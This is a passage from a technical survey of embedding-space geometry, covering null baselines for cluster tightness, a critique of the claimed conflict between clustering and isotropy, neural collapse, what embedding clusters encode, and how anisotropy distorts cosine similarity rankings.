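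Rudman and Eickhoff handle small samples by blending in a more stable covariance matrix, and their method can be adapted to clusters. The natural matrix to blend in is the covariance of all centred vectors pooled across clusters, though this makes the clusters look more alike than they are. Where no larger sample exists, the standard alternative is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix. This raises the isotropy score, because the identity matrix is perfectly isotropic.

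A null baseline avoids some of these choices, because the same biases affect the real data and the comparison data. The simplest baseline is to shuffle the vectors among the clusters many times, keeping the cluster sizes fixed, and recompute every score each time. If shuffled clusters have centred cosines as close to zero as the real ones, the near-zero cosines are not evidence about the real clusters. For the spectral scores, shuffling gives the values expected from clusters of the same sizes assigned at random.

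Random partitions are too weak a baseline for some claims, however, because k-means finds tight groups in any elongated cloud, even one without clusters. The analyst can control for this with a matched Gaussian, drawing vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real data, then clustering and scoring them in the same way.

Abrahao ran both baselines on the mean hidden states of tokens in language models, measuring how tight clusters are relative to the distances between them. For about 500 frequent tokens per model, k-means clusters were 20 to 31 times as tight as shuffled ones. That comparison alone is not strong evidence of learned categories, because matched Gaussian clouds, which contain no language, gave ratios of 12 to 25. With around 25,000 tokens, the ratios were 703 to 865 for the real vectors and 458 to 769 for the Gaussian ones. The real ratios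 were only 1.1 to 1.75 times the Gaussian ones.

Abrahao treats that factor as a lower bound on learned structure. If real clusters stretch the cloud along the lines between them, the matched Gaussian is stretched the same way because it has the same covariance matrix. A Gaussian baseline can therefore understate clustering, while a random partition overstates it, and reporting both gives a range. Neither baseline measures how many directions a cluster fills, so claims about isotropy still require the per-cluster spectrum.

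## Whether a space can be clustered and isotropic at once

A centred cosine near zero reveals little about clusters, but clusters do constrain the shape of the whole space. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue that a set of points cannot both contain well-defined clusters and be isotropic, as measured by IsoScore. If they are right, the uneven variance of text embeddings might simply result from sorting texts into groups. Their argument explains why a space with two or three groups is anisotropic, but it fails when the groups outnumber the dimensions.

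### The argument

Mickus and colleagues write clustering, isotropy and classification as three quantities to maximise and compare the best arrangement of points for each.

For clustering they start from the silhouette score, which is high when vectors lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. They replace it with a sum over all pairs of vectors,

$$O_S = \sum_{x}\sum_{x'} s(x, x')\,\|x - x'\|^2$$

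where $s$ is −1 if the two vectors have the same label and +1 if they have different labels. Small distances within a group and large distances between groups both raise the sum.

For isotropy they use the fact that IsoScore rises with the cosine between the vector of variances and the vector of ones. Each variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of points, so they replace the cosine with

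$$O_I = \sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \|x - x'\|^2$$

Isotropy requires every pair of points to be far apart, including pairs within a group, but clustering requires pairs within a group to be close. Mickus and colleagues therefore conclude that the two goals agree only if no two points have the same label.

For classification they consider a linear classifier, which has one vector $c$ per label and scores a text vector $x$ by the dot product

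$$x \cdot c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x\|^2 + \|c\|^2 - \|x - c\|^2\right)$$

Training can raise the score for the correct label by lengthening the text's vector or the label's vector, or by bringing the two closer together. Mickus and colleagues infer that the best arrangement puts all texts with the same label at a single point, so a linear classifier produces clusters and therefore anisotropy. They conjecture that the output embeddings of deep networks trained to classify will also tend to be anisotropic. They offer the same argument as an explanation for Ait-Saada and Nadif's finding that anisotropic embeddings can cluster texts well.

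### The experiment

To test this, they trained linear classifiers on four labelling tasks, two with sentence vectors from a small Sentence-BERT model and two with word2vec vectors. They kept the language models fixed and updated the vectors and the classifier together 1,000 times. After each update they computed the silhouette score for the correct labels and the IsoScore.

| Task | Items | Correlation of silhouette and IsoScore |
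|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative opinion | 10,662 | −0.808 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9,842 | −0.878 |
| Part of speech | 11,462 | −0.947 |
| Broad word category, such as animal or food | 2,275 | −0.978 |

In all four tasks the silhouette score rose as the IsoScore fell, and the rank correlations between the two scores were below −0.998. Mickus and colleagues repeated the test on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark with three Sentence-BERT models and found correlations between −0.84 and −0.94.

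These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from measurements taken at successive moments of the same training process. Any quantity that rises steadily has a rank correlation near −1 with any quantity that falls steadily, even if the two trends have unrelated causes.

The classifier's gradient also explains the fall in IsoScore without appealing to a general conflict. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a text vector is

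$$\sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)\,c_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels, the two coefficients are equal and opposite, so the gradient is always a multiple of $c_1 - c_2$. Plain gradient descent would move every sentence along nearly the same line, and the variance would grow in one direction out of 384. The Adam optimiser, which Mickus and colleagues used, rescales each coordinate and so only roughly follows this pattern.

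All of Mickus and colleagues' tests have far fewer labels than dimensions. The GLUE tasks have two or three labels each. For the word2vec tasks, the reported parameter counts are consistent with 4 part-of-speech labels and 26 word categories, and each word has 300 coordinates.

### Where the argument fails

The step from IsoScore to summed distances drops part of a formula. With variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along the principal components, the cosine is

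$$\cos(\mathbf{1}, \lambda) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Mickus and colleagues keep the numerator, which is proportional to the sum of all squared distances, and acknowledge that they ignore the denominator. Ignoring it is valid only if the length of the variance vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$, stays fixed. Otherwise the distances can grow while isotropy falls. A two-dimensional cloud with variances 1 and 1 has a total variance of 2 and an IsoScore of 1. Raising one variance to 10 increases the total to 11 and lowers the IsoScore to 0.20. Doubling every vector quadruples the squared distances but does not change the IsoScore.

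Fixing the length would not create the conflict either. $O_I$ depends only on the total over all pairs, so larger distances between groups can make up for smaller distances within them. Isotropy requires equal variance in every direction, but it does not matter which pairs of points contribute it.

The silhouette score puts equally little constraint on where the groups lie. If all members of a group coincide and no two groups share a position, every vector's cohesion is zero and its silhouette is exactly 1, wherever the group centres are.

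A space can therefore have both a perfect silhouette score and a perfect IsoScore. If a hundred texts instead of one are at each of the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the texts form four perfect clusters. The two coordinates still have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

The same construction works in any number of dimensions $d$. It puts $2d$ clusters of equal size one unit from the origin, in both directions along every axis. The mean is zero, and the coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance $1/d$, so the IsoScore is 1. The mean cosine is 0 because pairs from the same cluster, with cosine 1, are balanced by equally many pairs from opposite clusters, with cosine −1.

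The clusters need not be single points. If each is a round ball in which a typical vector lies 0.1 from the centre, the silhouette score in 384 dimensions is about 0.90. The IsoScore remains 1 because the balls add the same variance in every direction.

### When the conflict is real

The construction needs many clusters. If $K$ clusters have each shrunk to a point, the whole set consists of $K$ distinct positions, which span at most $K - 1$ dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted. Rudman and colleagues prove that a cloud using $k$ of $d$ dimensions equally has an IsoScore of $(k-1)/(d-1)$. The highest possible score for $K$ collapsed clusters is therefore

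$$\frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

as long as $K$ is no more than $d + 1$. In 384 dimensions, the size of the small Sentence-BERT model, this gives:

| Collapsed clusters | Highest possible IsoScore |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 0.026 |
| 59 | 0.149 |
| 193 | 0.499 |
| 385 or more | 1 |

With two or three labels, the conflict that Mickus and colleagues describe is unavoidable, and it appears well before the clusters collapse. Suppose two equally large, round clusters lie some distance apart in 384 dimensions. The separation of their centres accounts for some share of the total variance, and that share determines both scores:

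| Share of variance between the centres | Silhouette score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.001 |

IsoScore falls consistently as the silhouette score rises, but along a steep curve rather than a straight line. This would explain why the experiment found a near-perfect rank correlation but a weaker linear correlation.

Some modern embedding models offer a test outside this artificial setting because they accept a prompt that names the intended task, so the same text can get different vectors for different uses. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages with several such models. For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 dimensions, the IsoScore was 0.005 with classification prompts, 0.006 with clustering prompts,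 and 0.078 with sentence-similarity prompts. They take this as support for the trade-off proposed by Mickus and colleagues, though they do not establish what causes the difference.

The number of labels could explain it, since vectors need to vary in only a few directions to separate a few groups. Four of the five classification tasks that Tsukagoshi and Sasano used have two labels, and the fifth has five. With only the first two coordinates of each vector, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on these tasks, slightly above the 75.69 that E5-large scored with all 1,024. The clustering tasks sort texts into many more groups and needed more coordinates, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 0.8 points on them when cut to 128.

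### Neural collapse

The claim that classifiers shrink each class to a point has independent support from research on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of some image classifiers. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

1. The vectors of each class converge to their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. This shape is a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle.
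3. Each class's vector in the classifier lines up with its class mean.
4. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The pattern normally requires at most $d + 1$ equally large classes with unambiguous labels, and training that continues after the classifier stops making errors on its training data.

A regular simplex of $K$ points spreads its variance evenly over $K - 1$ dimensions, so a fully collapsed classifier reaches the ceiling in the first table. With $d + 1$ classes, its IsoScore is 1, and the end state that Mickus and colleagues predict for a linear classifier is perfectly clustered and isotropic.

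With exactly $d + 1$ equally large clusters, perfect isotropy forces all the centres to be equally far apart, so the distances between them cannot reflect that some classes are more alike than others. With more clusters the distances can differ, as in the axis construction, where any two centres are either √2 or 2 apart.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied classifiers with more than $d + 1$ classes. They assumed that all vectors have length 1 and that the loss concentrates on the hardest comparisons, and proved that the best arrangement puts each class vector as far as possible from the nearest combination of the others. For $d + 2$ to $2d$ classes, one best arrangement places the class vectors on the coordinate axes, in both directions. With $2d$ classes this is the axis construction, and their collapse theorem puts every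 text or image vector on the point of its class. The best arrangement for a linear classifier can therefore be the one that refutes the general claim.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small image network with two-dimensional output vectors on four classes: automobile, truck, cat and dog. The best arrangement is the four-point example, up to rotation. In all five runs, the network learned class vectors in which cat and dog were neighbours. When they fixed the class vectors beforehand with cat opposite dog, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two other arrangements. All three arrangements have the same IsoScore, so the score doesn't depend on which classes are neighbours.

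Having enough classes permits isotropy but does not guarantee it. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed deep networks without nonlinear steps and found that depth favours arrangements with fewer dimensions than the simplex. This is because matrices lose less of their size when multiplied together if that size is concentrated in a few directions. With ten classes and four weight matrices of fixed size, a two-dimensional arrangement produces scores about 20 times as large as the simplex does, which lowers the training loss. In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement they found puts the classes at the corners of a regular polygon in a plane. Its IsoScore in 384 dimensions would be 0.003 for any number of classes above two. Training can still settle on the simplex, and large width with random starting weights makes this more likely.

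### Next-token prediction

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier with one class for each vocabulary entry. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. The models had far more classes than hidden dimensions, which ranged from 64 to 1,024, so the number of classes did not limit isotropy.

Unequal class sizes lower the effective number of classes to about $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the data in class $k$. Tokens in these stories occur about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 32,000. This gives roughly 5,800 effective classes, still more than five times the largest number of dimensions.

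As the models grew, hidden states that preceded the same next token clustered more tightly, relative to the distances between these clusters. The directions of the cluster means also spread more evenly. The average cosine between the means fell to about 0.001, but this is weak evidence of even spread because Wu and Papyan subtracted the overall average, which pushes the cosine towards zero anyway. Their measure of uniformity, based on distances between pairs of means, is more informative. Across 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, it accounted for about half of the variation in validation loss.

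Collapse remains far from complete in ordinary language models. Abrahao examined the hidden states just before the last layer in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and split their variance into three parts:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between contexts that precede the same token | 79–91% |
| Differences between tokens in the same category | 4–13% |
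| Differences between ten categories of tokens | 4–12% |

GPT-2 XL was an exception, with shares of 69%, 4% and 28%. Clusters defined by tokens are therefore loose, and the shape of the variation within them strongly influences the global score.

The arrangement of the category centres still affects isotropy. If differences between ten category centres account for a tenth of the variance in a 768-dimensional space, and the remaining variance is equal in every direction, the IsoScore is 0.54 when the centres spread evenly over nine dimensions and 0.11 when they lie on one line.

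Abrahao also gives a reason why collapse should not finish. Take a category of two tokens, *a* and *b*. A model whose hidden states were identical in all contexts that call for this category could not prefer *a* in some of them and *b* in others. For this case Abrahao proves that

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

where $D$ is the variance of the hidden states within the category, $\bar q$ is the average probability of *a*, $R$ is the greatest allowed length of the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, and $I$ is the information that the context provides about the choice between them. A direct test on 286 pairs of tokens in four models measured only the variance that affects the choice. It exceeded the minimum in every case, typically by a factor of about 21. The theorem therefore rules out complete collapse where context matters but says little about the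 actual amount of variance.

In small transformers, the two kinds of structure appeared one after the other. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained models on an artificial language whose eight labels combined two colours with four shapes. Early in training, labels that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors. Later the label vectors moved towards equal separation.

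The label centres would have a participation ratio of 3.6 if their similarities depended only on the number of shared attributes, and 7 if they were equally separated. In the largest model, which has 64 dimensions, these ratios correspond to IsoScores of 0.04 and 0.10, ignoring variation within each label. Stronger clustering by label would therefore raise isotropy but preserve less information about which labels are alike.

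This sequence may not occur in real language models, which are usually trained on their text only once, while Zhao and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variance between token categories peaked at 15–21% early in training and then fell to about 6%. In four of six model sizes it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, so the categories did not dissolve as in the artificial language.

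### Centres and clusters

The covariance matrix of any clustered set splits exactly into two parts:

$$C = \sum_k p_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^{\top} + \sum_k p_k C_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of vectors in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is the cluster's mean, $C_k$ is its covariance and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The first sum describes where the cluster centres are, and the second describes the clusters' shapes. A local measurement subtracts each $\mu_k$, which removes the first sum, whereas a global IsoScore depends on both sums.

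A space can therefore be globally anisotropic because of where its centres lie, whatever the shape of each cluster. If two centres account for 80% of the variance in 384 dimensions, the global IsoScore cannot exceed 0.0015, even if both clusters are perfectly round. A space can also be globally isotropic when its clusters are not. Replacing each cluster in the axis construction with a short line along its own axis gives every cluster an IsoScore of 0, but the global score is still 1 because the lines add equal variance in all directions.

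Global anisotropy does not imply clusters, so the argument from clusters to anisotropy does not work in reverse. A single normal cloud stretched along one axis has a low IsoScore but no clusters. Mickus and colleagues raise the possibility that anisotropy implies clusters when they ask what structure lies behind the anisotropy of large language models.

In the invoice study, Ceccherini and colleagues attribute the anisotropy equally to vendors and accounting categories, arguing that almost every vendor belongs to one category and the two groupings expose nearly the same directions. For the sentence transformer on full-format invoices, a rough estimate from their uncentred cosines is that about 60% of the variance around the overall mean lies between the 59 k-means clusters, whose centres span at most 58 of 384 dimensions. Together these limit the IsoScore to about 0.39, even if each cluster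 is isotropic. The centres of the 12 accounting categories span at most 11 dimensions, so the two groupings could expose the same directions only if the 59 cluster centres lay close to an 11-dimensional subspace. Comparing how much variance each grouping removes, and in which directions, would show whether they do.

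## What clusters and dominant directions encode

Isotropy scores use only the positions of vectors, so they cannot show whether the texts in a cluster have similar meanings. To find out, researchers compare clusters with outside labels, such as human-annotated word senses, or remove part of the space and test how well the rest still works. In general-purpose models such as BERT, spelling and grammar often shape the clusters more than meaning does. In models trained on specialist text, the uses of a word can group almost perfectly by sense.

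### Deleting each cluster's dominant directions

Rajaee and Pilehvar adapted Mu and Viswanath's removal of the mean and leading principal components to contextual embeddings. They reasoned that clusters need not share the same dominant directions, so they grouped the vectors with k-means and treated each cluster separately. A vector $x$ in cluster $c$ becomes

$$x' = (x - \mu_c) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big((x - \mu_c) \cdot u_{c,j}\big)\, u_{c,j}$$

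where $\mu_c$ is the cluster's mean and $u_{c,1}, \dots, u_{c,m}$ are its top $m$ principal components.

They tested the method on the rated sentence pairs of the STS Benchmark and six similar datasets. For each pair, they averaged the token vectors of each sentence and took the cosine of the two averages. The table gives the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings on the STS Benchmark, multiplied by 100.

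| Treatment | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 47.4 | 56.0 |
| Global mean and components removed | 55.7 | 65.5 | 70.1 |
| Each cluster's mean and components removed | 62.3 | 66.0 | 71.4 |

Most of the gain came from the global treatment. Clustering added 6.6 points for GPT-2 but only 0.5 for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa. Still, the cluster version beat the global one in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets and three models.

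The comparison somewhat favours the cluster version because it has two settings to tune instead of one and can delete many more directions. For BERT, it removed 12 directions from each of 27 clusters, up to 324 in all, while the global version removed 15.

The method also subtracts each cluster's mean, so all clusters end up with the same centre and a vector's position no longer shows which cluster it came from. The scores still rose, which suggests that the cluster positions held little of the information that the similarity ratings depend on. Rajaee and Pilehvar do not report results for centring alone, so the separate effect of deleting directions is unknown.

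### Style and tense

Most of the clusters contained punctuation. A full stop has a different vector in every sentence, and Rajaee and Pilehvar suspected that the differences reflect sentence structure, which is the same in "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." even though the events differ. They tested this on 200 groups of six sentences with the same structure but different meanings. For the full stop, the comma, *the* and *of*, they measured what proportion of a token's nearest neighbours came from the same group. Deleting the dominant directions lowered that proportion, so these directions had encoded sentence structure.

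Their second experiment used verbs from SemCor, a set of about 37,000 sentences with annotated word senses. They kept verbs with at least two senses that each occurred ten times or more, and measured the average Euclidean distance between one use of a verb and its other uses.

| Model | Same tense, same sense | Same tense, different sense | Different tense, same sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
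| GPT-2, directions deleted | 9.32 | 9.53 | 9.49 |
| BERT | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| BERT, directions deleted | 10.31 | 10.50 | 10.32 |
| RoBERTa | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| RoBERTa, directions deleted | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.89 |

In all three original models, changing a verb's tense moved its embedding farther than changing its sense did. In BERT, the tense change added 1.43 to the distance and the sense change added 0.80. After the deletion, tense added almost nothing and sense mattered more.

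But the deletion also removed most of the effect of word sense on distance. In BERT, a difference in sense added 6.0% to the distance before the deletion and only 1.8% after it. The dominant directions therefore held information about meaning as well as grammar. GPT-2 is the exception. In its original vectors, uses with different senses were slightly closer together than uses with the same sense, and the deletion reversed this.

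### Spelling against sense

A change of tense usually changes a verb's spelling too, so the verb experiment cannot separate the effects of grammar and spelling. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of spelling directly in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*. They took English and German words whose uses annotators had grouped by sense and clustered BERT's vectors for those uses, using the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 2 to 10. They compared the clusters with other groupings by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

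| BERT vectors | Agreement with spelling | Agreement with sense |
|---|---|---|
| English, layer 1 | 0.907 | 0.022 |
| English, layer 12 | 0.389 | 0.116 |
| English, layer 12, dictionary form | 0.077 | 0.158 |
| German, layer 12 | 0.439 | 0.119 |
| German, layer 12, dictionary form | 0.150 | 0.161 |

In layer 1 the clusters almost entirely reflect word form, such as singular or plural. Form has a weaker effect in layer 12, but still a stronger one than sense. For the rows marked "dictionary form", Laicher and colleagues replaced only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form. The clusters' agreement with sense rose, but only to about 0.16.

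They also used the clusters to estimate how much each word's meaning changed between two historical periods. With the dictionary form, the estimates' correlation with human judgements rose from 0.123 to 0.624 in German but fell from 0.205 to 0.168 in English.

The period a text came from also influenced the clusters. In German, the clusters' agreement with period was 0.110 in layer 12, nearly as high as their agreement with sense. Part of this is again due to spelling, because older texts have the spelling *Ackergeräth* (farm equipment) where newer ones have *Ackergerät*. A word's position in its sentence had hardly any effect.

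### The senses of "Planck"

Clusters can match word senses much more closely when the model has been trained on text about the subject. Simons (2024), in *Meaning at the Planck Scale?*, studied the word "Planck", which in physics can refer to the physicist Max Planck, a space telescope, a system of units, a constant, a radiation law, an equation or a German research society. Simons labelled 2,900 uses in papers on astrophysics and particle physics and 1,186 uses in Wikipedia articles on physics. The vectors came from five BERT-type models, and each was the average of a token's last four hidden states. BERT was trained on general text, SciBERT on biomedical and computer science papers, and astroBERT, PhysBERT and Astro-HEP-BERT on astronomy or physics papers.

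In one test, Simons averaged all the vectors for each sense into a prototype and assigned every use to the prototype with the highest cosine. The results were scored with F1, which combines the share of predictions for a sense that are correct with the share of that sense's uses that the method finds. On the research papers, the three physics models scored above 0.98 however many senses were included, while BERT fell from about 0.96 with two senses to 0.92 with six. These scores are slightly inflated because each prototype included the uses it had to classify.

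The other test formed groups without using labels. Simons ran k-means with as many clusters as there were senses and measured each cluster's purity as the standard deviation of its sense counts divided by their mean. With $l$ senses, this ratio is 0 when all senses are equally common and $\sqrt{l-1}$ when only one is present. Simons averaged the ratios, weighted by cluster size, and divided by $\sqrt{l-1}$, so a score of 1 means that every cluster holds a single sense.

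On the research papers, the three physics models always scored above 0.95, and above 0.99 when there were few senses. SciBERT reached at most 0.96 and BERT at most 0.92. With the six most common senses, random clusters would score about 0.50, because the telescope and the units account for 84% of the uses. That is still well below the scores above.

High purity does not mean that each sense has its own cluster. With five or six senses, all the models split common senses over several clusters and missed some rare ones. Rare senses hardly affect a score weighted by size, and two of the six senses have only 52 uses each.

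Simons also clustered more than 300,000 unlabelled uses from papers published over three decades. In PhysBERT's vectors, the telescope cluster grew rapidly from 2007, overtook the units cluster in 2012–2013 and peaked in 2014. The telescope operated from 2009 to 2013, and its first map of the whole sky appeared in 2013. The clustering did not use dates, so this match is good evidence that the cluster corresponds to a meaning.

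Isotropy did not predict how well a model separated the senses. astroBERT was the most anisotropic of the five models by mean cosine (nearly 0.5 on the Wikipedia text), but it separated the senses better than BERT and SciBERT.

The senses of "Planck" are easy to separate because phrases such as "Max Planck Society" or "Fokker–Planck equation" nearly determine which one is meant. Ordinary words produce more mixed clusters. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), the uses of *bank* separated the building from the financial institution, but sentence structure, formatting and frequency also shaped the clusters. The uses of *the* grouped mainly by syntax and included a region for vehicles.

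### Neighbourhoods in the embedding table

Meaning is also visible in the embedding table, before any layer has mixed in context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, divided RoBERTa's table into 200 k-means clusters and inspected each one. They judged that 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, such as body parts, countries or negative adjectives. They set aside 74, most of which held only symbols and word fragments. Many of the remaining clusters grouped words by capitalization, word class or an ending such as "-ing".

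Naming clusters after looking at them is subjective, so the study added a statistical test. It used published ratings of words for five properties, including how pleasant, concrete or taboo each word is. For each cluster, the study tested whether the ratings were less likely than those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. At a threshold of 0.00005, 73 clusters had significant results on at least one property, whereas chance alone would produce an average of 0.05 false positives across the 1,000 tests. But the test does not identify what a cluster is about. One of the clusters with significant taboo ratings contained medical terms, where words such as "cancer" probably raised the ratings.

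Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, looked at the neighbourhood of each token instead of dividing the table into clusters. They took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed for 95% of their variance. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension. These are some of their results for GPT-2 medium:

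| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vector | 605 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zig |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Tokens with a lower count tend to have more coherent neighbours. Lee and colleagues describe this finding as qualitative and did not score coherence. Tokens with high counts are often word fragments, so the pattern may partly reflect the difference between whole words and fragments. The listed neighbours are also only a handful of the 1,200 used for each count.

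The result fits poorly with the idea that isotropic clusters indicate semantic structure. A low count means a few directions hold most of the variance, so the most coherent neighbourhoods in this table are the least isotropic by variance.

A token's nearest neighbours can depend on vector length. In high dimensions, two long vectors of length $r$ are usually nearly perpendicular and lie about 1.4$r$ apart, while a very short vector lies only about $r$ from both. Short rows of the embedding table can therefore be the nearest neighbours of nearly every other token, whatever the tokens mean. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found this in most of the eleven models tested. In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others.

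These short rows distort estimates of intrinsic dimension that rely on distances to the nearest few neighbours. With the Levina–Bickel method and five neighbours, deleting the shortest tenth of rows cut the estimate for Qwen 3.8-27B from 754 to 74, and scaling all rows to length 1 cut it to 34. In the Pythia models, the estimate for the full table rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, but it stayed between 9.5 and 17 without the short rows. Quemy did not test Lee and colleagues' count, but any neighbourhood drawn by Euclidean distance could have the same problem. Cosine distance largely avoids it.

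### Frequency, position and source

A word's frequency in the training data also affects the geometry. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), the smallest sphere enclosing all of a word's contextual embeddings was larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.63 between its radius and log frequency. According to *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025), the isotropic clusters and manifolds that Cai and colleagues found reflect word frequency. Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that words of similar frequency occupy the same regions, and this pattern weakened after they deleted directions.

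Clusters can even reflect the number of tokens in a word. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) reports that when the token vectors of each word in BERT are averaged, words with the same number of tokens cluster together in a plot of the length of their mean vector against their variance, especially in the early layers.

A token's position in the text can also produce structure. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) identifies directions that encode token position regardless of language. The shapes along these directions resemble the rolled-up sheet that Cai and colleagues found along the directions of greatest variance in models that read from left to right. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a more artificial experiment that added vectors for various concepts to a model's hidden states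 at one of ten positions. In Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting states within a single layer formed ten clusters, each corresponding to a position rather than a concept.

When whole documents are embedded, their source often has the strongest influence on the clusters. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered summaries of bills in the US Congress together with senators' tweets, and found that most clusters consisted mainly of one or the other. They removed the source information with linear erasure, which makes the smallest linear change to the vectors that leaves them uncorrelated with a given label. They tested this on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders covering 21 policy topics, and clusters matched the topics better after erasure in all ten embedding models. For the small sentence transformer MiniLM, topic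 purity rose from 0.269 to 0.411.

### Checks before calling a cluster semantic

A good silhouette score does not indicate what the clusters encode. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used two models to embed summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources. The silhouette score favoured two clusters for both models. With E5-small, the clusters matched the sources, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.85. With MiniLM, the index was near zero.

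An analyst needs to compare clusters with spelling, frequency, position, length and source as well as meaning, and to check each agreement against the level expected by chance. If Laicher and colleagues had compared their clusters only with word senses, they would have found weak agreement and had no explanation for it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the vectors. Its success shows that the vectors contain information about the label, but not that the clusters follow it, so a successful probe for meaning is not evidence of semantic clusters. On court summaries from three sources, a linear probe on MiniLM's vectors scored 0.986 at identifying the source, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the clusters matched the same sources poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.08.

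A linear probe can fail even when the vectors still encode the property. Kiepura and colleagues erased the source from E5-small's vectors using the true labels, and the linear probe's score dropped from 0.999 to 0.615, but a small neural network could still recover the source with a score of 0.880.

Erasing a suspected nuisance, such as the source, comes closest to a causal test. The analyst then clusters the vectors again and checks whether the new clusters match the meaning labels better. This has to be measured directly, because erasing more of the nuisance does not always improve the match. On the policy documents, Kiepura and colleagues compared two erasure methods that used no source labels. The method that hid the source better (probe score 0.713 against 0.879) gave lower topic purity (0.263 against 0.320).

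Removal works best when the nuisance label has few values, since linear erasure of a label with $C$ values can delete up to $C - 1$ dimensions. Fan and colleagues saw no improvement in retrieval when they erased outlet labels from news article embeddings. Their articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. The invoice clusters would be harder to remove, because erasing hundreds of vendors could delete most of the sentence transformer's 384 dimensions, along with the accounting categories.

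## What anisotropy does to similarity scores and to trained classifiers

Anisotropy can distort the results of any system that compares vectors directly by cosine, such as a search engine ranking documents against a query. It matters much less when a trained layer takes the vectors as input, because that layer can subtract a shared offset and shrink a dominant direction. Much of the disagreement about whether isotropy helps comes from studies that tested different uses.

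### How an offset changes the nearest neighbour

Suppose a search engine holds two documents, A at (4, 3) and B at (3, −4), and receives a query at (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, and A is closer to the query than B by both cosine and Euclidean distance. Adding the constant vector (20, 40) moves the query to (25, 40), A to (24, 43) and B to (23, 36).

| Document | Distance from query, before and after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
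|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | 0.80 | 0.9988 |
| B | 4.47 | 0.60 | 0.99995 |

The distances stay the same, but B now has the higher cosine. The step from the query to B, (−2, −4), is parallel to the offset, so after the shift it changes the vector's length but hardly changes its direction. An outlier dimension with a nearly constant value is such an offset along one axis. If its value also varies from text to text, it can dominate the ranking too.

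The narrowing of the range does no harm to rankings by itself. Take vectors of length 1 whose deviations $u$ and $v$ from the mean $\mu$ are perpendicular to $\mu$. Then

$$\cos(x, y) = \|\mu\|^2 + (1 - \|\mu\|^2)\cos(u, v)$$

The raw cosine is an increasing linear function of the centred cosine, so pairs keep the same order under both. Only fixed thresholds fail, such as a rule that treats every pair above 0.8 as duplicates.

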